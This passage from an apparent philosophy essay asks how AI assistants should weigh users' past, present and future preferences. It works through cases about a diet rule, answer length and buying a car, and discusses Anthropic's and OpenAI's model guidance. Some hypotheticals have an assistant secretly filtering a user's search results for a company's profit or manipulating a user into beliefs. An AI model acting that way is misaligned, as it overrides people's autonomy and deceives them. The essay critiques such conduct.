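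Alice's case gives unusually good support to people who think that abandoned desires still count. She wanted the assistant to refuse her even if she later asked for the food, so her desire was not conditional on her continuing to have it. Someone who gives priority to global preferences will ask whether she still wants a healthy life overall. If she does, tonight's request is a local craving. If she has decided that a life of dieting isn't worth it, her global preference has changed too.

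On Pettigrew's view, whether an assistant should order food for a user depends on how much weight each of her selves gets. Suppose her past self rates ordering at −6, her present self at 5 and her future self at −2, and all three rate refusal at 0. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, ordering scores 0.7, so the assistant should order. If the past self's weight rises to 0.3 and the present self's falls to 0.4, ordering scores −0.4, so the assistant should refuse. An assistant that relied on such a sum would be settling the disagreement between her selves by its choice of weights.

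The theories agree about Nadia. She almost certainly wanted long answers only for as long as she kept wanting them, so if she no longer does, her past desire gives the assistant no reason to write them. The assistant only has to find out what she wants now.

The views differ most about Omar, but on each of them the answer depends partly on what he will come to want. This is true even of the view that only his present values count, if he cares at all about his later self. So he has a reason to hear the forecast, unless he would rather not know. That doesn't mean the assistant may act on the forecast for him.

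### Should an assistant act on a forecast?

Projection bias makes Omar's confidence weak evidence that the assistant is wrong, and the assistant could draw on what happened to thousands of other new parents. But forecasts of large changes are often wrong because large changes are uncommon. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 17.5 percent of events brought large changes, with a margin of error that runs from about 13 to 22 percent.

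Suppose an assistant correctly predicts 80 percent of such changes, but also predicts a change after 20 percent of the events that bring none. Out of 1,000 events, 175 bring a change, and it predicts 140 of these. It also wrongly predicts a change after 165 of the other 825, so only 140 of its 305 predictions of change (46 percent) are correct. Having a child may change people more often than a typical event in the survey, which would make the forecast about Omar more reliable. He should still ask how often such forecasts have been right.

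A forecast can also cause the change it predicts. Suppose an assistant predicts that a user will lose interest in philosophy, so it stops suggesting philosophy to her. She then reads less of it and loses interest. If 30 out of 100 such users would have lost interest anyway, and 60 do once the suggestions stop, the company will record the forecast as right 60 percent of the time, even though the assistant caused half of those changes.

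Carroll and colleagues rightly say that an assistant influences a user's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have had the assistant done nothing. A company could estimate the difference by forecasting the preferences of a group of users and acting on the forecasts for only a random half of them. It is less clear what counts as doing nothing. If the assistant has suggested philosophy every week for a year, stopping could count as an intervention, but so could each new suggestion. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution where it is hard to say what doing nothing would be.

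Acting on a forecast of a user's preferences can be paternalistic even if the forecast is reliable and doesn't help bring those preferences about. If the assistant quietly leaves two-seaters out of Omar's search results, it makes a decision about his money on behalf of preferences he doesn't have. Unlike a patient with advanced dementia, he is a competent adult who can hear the forecast and decide for himself. But he can't object to a forecast he doesn't know about. This secrecy would be especially worrying if the company earned more from one kind of car, since it could claim that he was going to want that kind.

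### Asking, informing, keeping options open and acting

If Alice knows the answer, the assistant can learn whether she has changed her mind or merely has a craving by asking, "Do you want to drop the rule, or just make an exception tonight?" But if it orders the food as soon as she answers, her rule has done little for her, because she made it for evenings when she would want an exception. The assistant could have avoided this by asking her, when she set the rule, how she wanted to be able to cancel it. She might have chosen a half-hour wait, or a rule that she can cancel only in the morning. Either would protect her from a passing craving without binding her to a diet she has rejected for good.

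If she made no such arrangement, the assistant should remind her of the rule and then do as she says. Under any of the theories, she may really have changed her mind, and the assistant can't easily tell whether she has. Refusing would also achieve little, since she can order the food herself.

Asking isn't always best, even when the user knows what she wants. Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure that Nadia now prefers short answers. A long answer she doesn't want wastes two minutes of her time. If a short answer is too brief for her, asking for more takes her ten seconds, and answering a question about length also takes ten seconds. On average, a long answer wastes 84 seconds, a question 10, and a short answer 3. The assistant should therefore write a short answer and offer to expand it. Acting on a guess is fine here because she will notice a mistake at once and can easily correct it.

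Asking Omar what he will want in a year is not much use, because he will probably report what he wants now. It is better for the assistant to tell him once that many new parents in his position change cars within a year, how sure it is of this, and where the information comes from. This may also influence him, but he can see the influence and dispute the claim.

The assistant can also suggest a way to keep his options open, such as leasing the sports car for a year. If leasing costs 1,500 more than owning the car for that year, and selling it after a year would lose him 5,000, leasing is cheaper on average when the chance that he will want to sell is above 30 percent. A lease gives him the car he wants now and lets him change it easily later, so his present and future selves may both prefer this suggestion to an assistant that says nothing. Of the options here, suggesting a lease comes closest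 to passing the ParetoUD test.

However, keeping options open usually favours the later self over the earlier one. Some things are also worth having only if a person commits to them, so an assistant that always suggested the reversible choice would give poor advice about marriage or writing a long novel.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It tells Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind them and the unstated standards she would expect an answer to meet. It also tells Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life and to give weight to her "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic.

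According to the document, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so it is fine for Claude to write it for her. The situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. This is a small version of Alice's problem, since what the user said earlier about what she wants affects how Claude should treat her later request.

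But the test doesn't specify *when* the person reflects. After his conversion, Bob might reflect carefully and endorse everything the software did to him. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by also restricting how an assistant may influence people. The constitution describes flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. A developer can apply these standards without deciding which Alice or which Bob is right. They rule out manipulating Bob into believing conspiracy theories, even if he will be grateful afterwards. They also count against flattering Alice into feeling fine about her diet, though perhaps not against honest reassurance.

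The constitution gives Claude little basis for acting on a forecast of what a user will later want. Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Anthropic calls the question of how much latitude to give users, which means balancing their well-being against their autonomy, "frankly, a difficult one".

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document, the Model Spec. The latest revision came out on October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements. The revision organises the rules around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and adds guidance on memory and personalisation. The announcement doesn't cover how a model should choose between a user's earlier and later preferences.

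Earlier revisions dealt with related problems. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 rule that an assistant should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, along with a preference for reversible actions. Both would count against secretly filtering Omar's search results. The October 2026 revision changed the guidance on side effects, which had included the preference for reversible actions. A section added in October 2025 discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

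OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions, and it lets users override some default settings. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from the company, developers and users. As of the September 2025 revision, a developer's instruction ranked above a user's. But Alice's rule and her request for fast food both come from the user, so the assistant can't use rank to choose between them.

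OpenAI also commits to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit her. That would rule out converting Bob to keep him watching. It doesn't settle the second version of Alice's case, in which the company may sincerely believe it is benefiting her because she ends up satisfied.
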